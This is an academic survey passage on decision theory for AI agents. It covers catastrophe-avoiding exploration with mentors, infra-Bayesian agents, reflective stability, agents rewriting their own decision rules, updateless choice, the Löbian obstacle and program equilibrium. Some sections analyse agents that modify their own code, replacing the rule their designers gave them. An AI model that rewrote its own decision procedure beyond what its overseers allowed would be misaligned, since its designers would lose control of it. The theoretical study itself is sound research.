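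*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial-and-error methods work only if catastrophe is assumed to be impossible. Some theorists assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state, or that someone resets it from time to time. Others judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a permanently terrible state is performing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would help.

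### Trying everything

The last standard, asymptotic optimality, is much easier to meet than vanishing regret. An agent meets the strong form if, in every world that a computer program could simulate, its prospects approach the best available from wherever it has ended up. Even this is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or reach a point where it no longer has any real opportunity to.

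They assume that the real world offers no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is something the agent tries only finitely often, though it keeps getting the chance. Say it opens a certain valve five times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the valve is opened a sixth time, and from then on pays the maximum reward forever.
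3. A program could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee covers it. But the agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never opens the valve a sixth time in the second one either, and always falls well short of what it could get.
4. That contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying everything, including every sequence of actions, for as long as opportunities arise.
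5. If one of those sequences has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and it goes on shrinking towards zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the means to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. This would be a severe loss for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person those means.

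The theorem applies to agents that researchers have already defined. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. Neither version specifies when the disaster will happen, and an agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up the guarantee in some worlds. People often do this. For example, one of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

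### What is a risky experiment worth?

A natural answer is that an agent shouldn't explore for its own sake. As *Musings on Exploration* puts it, the agent should try an action if it believes that the action is not a trap and that what it learns will be worth more than the reward it gives up. An agent that maximises expected utility over its whole future does this calculation automatically. AIXI, which considers every computable environment, is one such agent.

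Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent losing its curiosity. One button always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. The agent counts each step's reward as worth 90% of the previous step's, and it thinks there is a 25% chance that the second button pays from the very start. Trying that button once at the beginning is worth

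0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

on a scale where the first button is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 102/103 sure that the button will never pay, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. It stops for good. If the button in fact starts paying at step 150, the agent will never know. This seems a reasonable price for not having to try everything, and Cohen and colleagues think so too.

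Benson-Tilsen objects that the calculation may rest on bad reasoning that only exploration could correct, and that an agent using that reasoning may be unable to see the problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows an extreme case. For any policy that a program can carry out, however silly, AIXI can be given a strong initial belief that the world will behave normally as long as it follows the policy, but will give it no reward ever again once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

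While the agent obeys, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of its beliefs, so no observation ever counts against it. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 99%, it can expect at most about 0.01 from deviating, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it will obey as long as it expects more than that from the policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a prior of this kind can keep AIXI on any bandit arm whose average reward isn't zero. Such an agent is stuck like the one with the bees, even though it calculates the value of information perfectly.

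A dogmatic prior is contrived, but nobody has a principled way to tell good priors from bad ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration eases the problem. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Thompson sampling is one of the methods that Cohen and colleagues proved will try every action. So value of information settles the trade-off according to the agent's own beliefs, but leaves open what to do if those beliefs can't be trusted.

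### Pessimists and mentors

An agent can avoid unfamiliar actions and leave exploration to a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. This agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing program that people trust. It does this when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn model of the mentor and the world, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

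Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers couldn't have described.

The proof deliberately uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, the evidence fits both equally well, so the model's probability stays a fixed fraction of the real world's. A pessimistic enough agent always keeps this model among those it considers, so it regards causing the event as worthless.

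The agent may need to take nearly all of its belief into account. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the share of belief that the agent takes into account, w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is how probable the punishing model is relative to the true one. If c and w are each one in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1% means ignoring no more than one part in 100 million of the agent's belief. Watching the mentor for a long time first would in effect raise w. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will also avoid causing an unprecedented success. Cohen and Hutter accept that the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

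Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose after their negative theorem, maximises expected reward instead of being pessimistic, and explores only by letting a mentor act. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. It has the same two guarantees about performance and asking for help. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better on average than the mentor. It also did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and another exploring agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still enter a trap when acting alone if it generalises badly.

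These results concern the limit, and it is harder to bound the total damage along the way. In 2019 Kosoy obtained such a bound for worlds with finitely many states, given a mentor who acts safely and sometimes picks the best action. Plaut and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to infinitely many states, assuming that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. Its rate of asking falls to zero, as does its average regret measured against a mentor who starts from the same place.

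Average regret may fall very slowly. The bound on total regret grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, cutting the bound on average regret tenfold takes about 10²² times as many steps.

All of these agents need somebody who already knows how to avoid serious trouble. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

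### Worst cases without a prior

The pessimistic agent still has to assign probabilities before it can decide which models to ignore. An agent under Knightian uncertainty can instead choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over its set of distributions. But if it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, it may abandon its own plans, as in the Ellsberg urn example.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, changes the update. The series of posts called *Infra-Bayesianism* offers it as a remedy for agents whose prior is badly chosen or gives the true world no probability at all. Each member of the agent's set is now a pair: a weighted probability distribution, and a number called the offset. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent deletes them from the distribution but adds the value it expected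 from them to the offset. The value of an option is then

expected utility over the branches that remain + offset

and the agent still goes by the worst member of the set.

In the urn, a yellow ball won the agent $100 outright, and otherwise it planned to bet on black for the same prize. Here is how its two possible bets look once it learns that the ball isn't yellow:

| Share of yellow balls | Offset | Bet on red | Bet on black |
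|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| 1/3 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 2/3 | $66.67 | $100.00 | $66.67 |

Without offsets, the worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, and the agent switches to red. But in that urn it had an excellent chance of winning on yellow, and the offset takes this into account. The worst case for red is now $33.33 and for black $66.67, so the agent keeps to its plan, and it hasn't had to forget that a third of the balls are red. (The full rule also rescales the numbers, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

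The agent gives up separability, since its choice depends on what would have happened in branches that are now impossible. It also can't update without knowing its utility function. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

An agent that plans for the worst case can also learn. In Kosoy's thesis, each arm of a bandit has a fixed but unknown set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in each round. An arm may yield more than it guarantees, but the agent can't count on this, so Kosoy measures regret against the best reward that any arm guarantees, and proves an upper bound on that regret for certain families of hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) analyses such problems using a measure of how much an agent may have to lose because some hypotheses closely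 resemble its current model. In both works, the arms stay available from round to round, so neither result removes the problem of traps.

### A worst-case agent in code

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program that learns this way. A set of distributions is usually infinite, but only its corners can be the worst case, and the update never creates new corners, so the program needs to store only the corners. Given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

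In one test, the first arm's chance of paying 1 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change every round. The program always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. It would keep doing so even if the first arm paid better for a long time, because an adversary might be trying to lure it into switching. A Bayesian agent certain that the first arm was better did worse in the worst case, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

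Their main experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. These are the only payoffs in a safe world, but in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance is 1% and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The agent survives the loss but can't win back 1,000 in that time, so the loss is irreversible in practice.

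The Bayesian agents began with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was risky as Knightian uncertainty, but used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which. "Greedy" agents always took the option that currently looked best.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
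|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
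| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior seems to have pulled the trapped arm until it lost 1,000 and then stopped. An agent that did this would take that loss in 63% of runs, close to the reported rate of 0.65. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once. In mostly safe worlds, the same caution made it pull the worse arm 99 times out of 100, for a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the well-informed Bayesian. It pulled the better arm too rarely to learn that it was harmless.

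Even without worst-case reasoning, a greedy Bayesian should avoid the trap once it knows which arm is which, provided it gives a risky world a prior probability above 4%. At 4% the expected losses from the two arms are equal, because each pull of the better-paying arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and each pull of the other arm loses 0.4 in a safe one. The failure therefore required a prior that was wrong and very confident that the world was safe. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to choose this probability, but still has to think of the risky world and include it among the hypotheses.

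The program also faced Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth 10a on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10a, so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The program took both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it. Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the fact that the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. In effect, they had written in the supposition rule by hand. An EDT agent would make the same choices, though Aryal and colleagues think it would do so for the wrong reason.

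They describe the program as a proof of concept. It handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems in which each round is independent, so it can't yet plan a series of steps around a trap. Scaling it to continuous states or neural networks remains an open problem. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret per round doesn't shrink with experience.

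## Would an agent choose to keep its own decision rule?

A program that can edit its own code can choose whether to keep its decision rule. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no incentive to replace that rule. Designers have a practical reason to want this stability, because an agent without it may soon replace the rule they gave it.

Reflective stability differs from dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's later preferences to agree with its plan. A resolute agent with Buchak's risk-weighted rule stores its plan for the Allais tree and carries it out. When the 11% event happens, the agent would rather gamble than follow the plan, but it has no reason to rewrite itself because it will follow the plan anyway. An agent whose plans and preferences always agree would still rewrite itself if someone offered a million dollars to anyone running different code. Stability, like success,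 is therefore best judged on fair problems.

A decision rule isn't good just because it permits an agent to keep using it. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) point out in *Choosing How to Choose* that a rule that permits every act also permits keeping that rule.

### Rules that recommend against themselves

Pettigrew and colleagues test decision rules by imagining a client who leaves instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which decision the broker will face. The test doesn't require an agent to rewrite its own rule, but an agent about to hand over to a successor is in much the same position as the client. A rule is self-undermining if a client who used it to choose the broker's instructions would refuse to let the broker follow it.

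For example, suppose there is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between a safe £1 million and a stock with the same odds and prizes as the gamble in the Allais tree. Otherwise, the client gets £1 million. A client who uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would buy the stock if facing the choice personally, but when deciding in advance tells the broker to take the safe £1 million.

A client who would play safe in person may also want the broker to choose differently. If the other 89% pays nothing, instructing the broker amounts to choosing between Allais's lotteries L3 and L4, and a client who prefers L4, as many people do, will tell the broker to buy the stock. Every violation of independence produces a case like this. Expected-utility maximisers avoid this conflict if the state of the world doesn't depend on their choices. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that, under that condition,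 a client who maximises expected utility does best by having the broker do the same with the client's own probabilities, whatever decisions the broker might face.

The odds in the stockbroker case are contrived, but Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, gives an example with more ordinary uncertainty. Someone will offer a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, at a price between £0 and £10, with all prices equally likely. Suppose the client gives the player an even chance and again uses r(p) = p². In person, the client would pay up to £2.50. But if asked in advance to set the highest price the broker may pay, the same client would forbid all bets. With a limit of £2.50, the broker has a 12.5% chance of buying the bet and winning, and the same chance of buying it and losing. The rule gives the win a weight of under 2% and the loss a weight of over 23%. By this rule, a £2.50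 limit is about 17 pence worse than never betting. An expected-utility maximiser would set the limit at £5 in both cases.

Pettigrew and colleagues also ran calculations for decisions with two possible states and randomly drawn payoffs, using risk functions ranging from √p to p². The agent always preferred its choices to follow a risk function slightly different from its own. They have no general theorem for such ordinary kinds of uncertainty.

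They think this counts heavily against a rule. If the rule were the correct theory of rational choice, choosing as it requires would be irrational, even when the agent could do so without effort or error. A defender can answer that the agent should use the rule once, to pick a strategy, and then stick to that strategy. This is resolute choice again, and a program can do it. A defender can also say that the agent should stop updating by Bayes' rule, but Pettigrew and colleagues consider that a serious drawback.

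An agent can be open to a sure loss and still prefer to keep its own decision rule. Pettigrew describes an agent with the very cautious risk function r(p) = p³, which turns down two bets that together would have guaranteed it £1. In his example, the agent is equally likely to face this pair or a second pair, whose bets win or lose together. It still prefers refusing all the bets to any other strategy it could carry out, even though it knows it will sometimes give up a guaranteed £1.

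If an agent holds a set of probability distributions, judging options by their worst case can be self-undermining in the same way as Buchak's rule. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, but an agent with this rule often can't approve of a proxy who picks at random among the permitted options. The agent has to settle on one distribution and use it for every decision, which makes it hard to distinguish from an expected-utility maximiser.

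### Rewriting before the predictor looks

The guarantee for expected utility assumes that nothing in the world depends on how the agent chooses. Newcomb's predictor violates that assumption. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Thursday that the predictor will read its code on Friday and offer it the boxes on Saturday. Any change it makes to its code on Thursday will affect the prediction, so if the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. Pettigrew and colleagues don't count this against CDT, because choosing a rule here causes the agent to face a better problem later.

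But the rewritten agent doesn't follow FDT. Suppose a second predictor copied the agent's code on Wednesday, before the rewrite. Nothing the agent does on Thursday can affect her forecast, so it doesn't instruct its new self to leave her $1,000 behind. The new agent takes one box from predictors who looked after the rewrite and both boxes from those who looked before. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same division in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. CDT favours making an agent defect if someone can edit it after it has been copied but before it plays, though someone writing the program before the copying would do better to make it cooperate. A designer who wants an agent that takes one box from every accurate predictor therefore can't get it by building a CDT agent and letting it improve itself. A causal theorist can reply that the date ought to matter, since it determines what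 the agent can still influence.

An EDT agent would rewrite itself as well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading program that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, reads the program's code, and predicts perfectly whether it would give in to a demand for $100 million. He sends the demand if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program would pay. For a program that has received the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. These are the average losses for the two kinds of program:

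- One that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- One that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Paying never prevents a scandal. An EDT agent that foresaw this before the researcher read its code would change itself into one that refuses to pay.

### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money it could have kept by walking away. They wanted a case that wasn't open to the reply causal theorists can give to Newcomb's problem, that it merely rewards irrational people.

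A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more and looks worth at least $1.50. A CDT agent holds the forecast fixed, sees an expected profit of at least 50 cents, and buys. But the box it takes contains money only a quarter of the time:

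0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent counts its purchase as evidence about the forecast and buys nothing.

Now suppose the seller made her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind itself to a choice on Tuesday, so it treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event it can forecast. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20 cents. It has lost money for certain, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The rule it will use on Tuesday is at fault, since an EDT agent that knew it would switch to CDT overnight would also pay.

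Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent has a reason to change its mind, because it can influence the forecast only before the scan. In the sale, the forecast is already fixed on Monday, and the only relevant change overnight is that the agent comes to regard the purchase as its own act rather than as an event to predict.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. One of them will still look worth at least $1.05, and the buyer will lose about 5 cents on average. People are often this predictable in rock-paper-scissors. After about 2.2 million rounds, one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost.

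A buyer with a coin the seller can't predict could choose a box at random and make at least 50 cents on average. The seller can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent chooses deliberately and is predictable again.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), denies that CDT requires the purchase. On the version he prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the agent's leaning towards a box already counts as evidence about the forecast. Leaning towards either box makes the other look better, so the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may then be better than buying, or that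 the norms of rationality may give no answer. This is a reasonable account of a person who can't decide between two boxes, but a deterministic program has to return something, and a seller who has its code can predict its output by running it.

A different defence makes the CDT agent risk-averse. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar case in which the agent can take one of two boxes or a sure $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a predictor has tried to leave the agent with an empty one. An ordinary CDT agent always values at least one box at $50 or more, so it never takes the $40. Suppose instead that the agent uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected it to take the $40 and 25% likely for each box. It then values each box at only $31.25 and takes the $40. But Solomon grants that an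 agent sure enough that the predictor expected it to take the $40 would go back to the boxes. The same happens in the sale. A risk-averse buyer who is evenly split between the boxes declines, but once it expects to decline, it becomes fairly confident that both boxes are full, so it buys after all. The defence also relies on a rule that can recommend against its own use.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a version of CDT that judges each option by the worst of several distributions. An agent using it buys nothing, since for each box there is a distribution under which that box is probably empty, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems right for programs whose code other people can read. The argument is weaker for people, because it depends on how well anyone can predict a buyer who is trying to be unpredictable.

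### Paying after the coin has landed

CDT and EDT agents want to rewrite themselves because acts that look best in the moment differ from those they would have chosen in advance. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by always doing what it would have chosen in advance. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised the hardest test of updateless choice.

Omega, a being who is completely honest and an excellent predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hear about all this only now, and you will never meet Omega again. Judged from before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

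1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Judged from now, paying loses you $100 and brings you nothing.

CDT and EDT agents keep the $100, though they would have rewritten themselves to pay if they had known about the game early enough. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself because it already follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its starting beliefs. No other program could therefore score higher under those beliefs, as long as the problem is fair and working out the policy uses no resources. This is the main argument for updateless choice, which is reflectively stable almost by definition.

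One of Nesov's readers suggested imagining the opposite result, in which the coin lands heads and Omega says it would have given you $10,000 if you had been the kind of person who pays. You would then wish you had been. In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing.

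The symmetrical game doesn't settle whether to pay in the original one, where half of those who pay lose $100. On the standard view, which Schwarz defends, an irrational act can leave you better off, so you may have been right yesterday to want to be someone who pays and still have no reason to pay today. Nesov made paying harder to justify by supposing that the coin was deterministic and would have landed tails in nearly every possible world, so that hardly any version of you receives the $10,000.

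### Which beliefs should the policy start from?

The $4,950 depends on giving each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, which the agent no longer does. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that probability comes from, since the agent first learns of the coin from Omega. An agent could choose its policy using its beliefs from when it was switched on, from just before Omega arrived, or from any time between, and those beliefs would differ.

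Another reader of Nesov's post showed how much this can matter by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the starting probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that started with p = 0.4 refuses, because $2,970 is less than $4,000. It still refuses after it has met Omega and not No-mega. Others replied that No-mega should have a tiny probability from the start. They may be right, but an agent that started with a larger one has no way to correct the weight it gives to the two cases.

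Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar problem for a CDT agent that follows whatever policy it would have committed itself to before its first decision. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The agent takes one box because its first decision comes before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes. Its choice of boxes therefore depends on whether it faced an earlier decision that seems irrelevant. An agent following this policy rule would also refuse to pay the seller 20 cents on Monday, since refusing both offers is better. But it would still buy a box, because her forecast came before its first decision.

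Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments because they depend on the prior they start with. An agent with a bad prior is stuck with the policy that the prior favours. Two updateless agents with different priors can also choose conflicting policies, such as demanding incompatible shares of a prize, and neither will change its demand merely because it has learned what the other believes. Soto accepts that updateless choice is exactly what you need if you only want to maximise expected value by a given prior, so the disagreement is over whether anyone should want that when they have good reason to distrust the prior.

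The difficulty gets worse when the uncertainty is logical. Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. To treat the digit like the coin, the agent must pick its policy with the beliefs it had before calculating the digit. But evaluating policies takes mathematics too. Nobody has found a principled way to choose how early those beliefs should be, because an early version of the agent that knows very little will misjudge what the policies lead to, while a later one may already have worked out the digit.

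Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, lists this question among the open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track. Another problem concerns agents that care about themselves in particular. Before being copied, such an agent might want its two copies to share a prize, but afterwards each copy wants the prize for itself. Dai's theory avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't have such preferences, though people seem to. It also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't.

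Dai also asks what to make of a population where most people follow updateless theories, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. When people are randomly paired for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the majority cooperate and the CDT followers defect, so the CDT followers do better. An agent in that population could gain by secretly switching to CDT, as long as the switch didn't affect how anyone else played. Dai thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares might have interested more philosophers if they had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

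### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even an agent with a satisfactory rule may be unable to approve of a successor that uses the same one. Take a program that acts only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the act is safe. It considers handing over to a faster program with the same rule. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, because a faster program is useful precisely for finding acts that the original would not have found. It needs a general argument:

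1. The successor will take an act only if PA proves that the act is safe.
2. If PA proves that an act is safe, it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the second step only for acts it can already prove safe. So the general argument fails, and so does the same argument about the program's own future self. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

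A program can get around the obstacle once by using stronger axioms than its successor. If it uses PA plus the assumption that PA's proofs of safety are correct, it can approve a successor that uses plain PA. That successor can approve only a program with weaker axioms than its own. A program that starts ten levels above PA allows ten handovers, each to a program that can prove less than the one before.

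Letting the program trust its later proofs leads to the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky also discovered. A program has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that it will do so later. Today it reasons that tomorrow's self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed, and it waits. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. If there were a deadline, the last self could not rely on a later one and would have to press. Without a deadline, the program proves something false, which is the kind of error that Löb's theorem keeps out of sound systems.

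Probabilities allow a weaker kind of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their logical inductors, which treat beliefs as prices, come to trust their own future beliefs. Roughly, if P is the reasoner's probability today and Q its probability for S on some later day, then in the limit

P(S, given that Q is at least p) is at least p

If a sentence were priced at 50 cents today and the reasoner could foresee a price of 80 cents next week, a trader could buy now and sell then. The reasoner also becomes confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can specify in advance. None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never has to be certain that its later beliefs are right. The statement about Q needs a slightly blurred threshold, because without one, a sentence that refers to its own future price could make the statement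 false.

This is progress on trusting a successor's beliefs, though it holds only in the limit and for a successor that continues the same process of reasoning. It leaves open whether the successor will act well on those beliefs. For example, the CDT agent that rewrites itself on Thursday trusts what its Saturday self will believe about the boxes, but wants to change what that self will do about them.

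## How should an agent treat its copies and programs that can read its code?

A program that hands over to a successor deals with code it can read. So does a program that meets a copy of itself, or one that trades with a program whose owner has published the code. The usual test for such encounters is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, discusses a version in which two strangers each choose between taking $1 and giving the other player $3:

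| | Other player gives | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $3 each | $0 for you, $4 for the other |
| You take | $4 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting, which leaves you $1 richer whatever the other player does.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, and both of you are deterministic programs with the same input. You will both return the same answer, so the only possible results are $3 each and $1 each. EDT and FDT agents therefore cooperate, while a CDT agent holds the copy's choice fixed and defects. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport made a similar argument that two people who know each other to be fully rational should cooperate, because they will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is much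 weaker for people than for programs, since nobody knows how closely two people's reasoning matches.

Most opponents are not copies, so researchers want an agent to do more than cooperate with itself. It should cooperate with any program that would cooperate in return, however that program is written. It should also be unexploitable, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines as never cooperating with an opponent that defects. It should give nobody a reason to threaten it, and it should do all this with a reasonable amount of computing. The programs in this section have the desired behaviour written directly into their code, and none of them calculates an expected utility.

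### Cooperating with identical text

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the main concept, program equilibrium, in 2004. In his setting, players submit programs instead of choosing acts. Each program receives the others' source code as input, and the programs' outputs determine the payoffs. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative example dates from the 1980s, when R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets $3. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

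The same trick supports many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's theorem. Players can achieve a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they could produce it by choosing independently, perhaps at random, and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. To achieve such payoffs, each program checks that the others are the agreed ones, plays its part if they are, and otherwise punishes.

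Two versions of CliqueBot defect against each other if their text differs at all, even if one author only adds a space or writes the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Authors who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but programs written separately are unlikely to match. An author could add a list of approved programs, but would then have to decide in advance which programs to trust.

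### FairBot and the helpful side of Löb's theorem

A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to predict its move and then copy that move, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. FairBot instead cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when its opponent does too.

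Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though their need for proof about each other might seem to leave them stuck. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", and write □ for "it is provable that".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
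3. By step 1, both are then true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and PA can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
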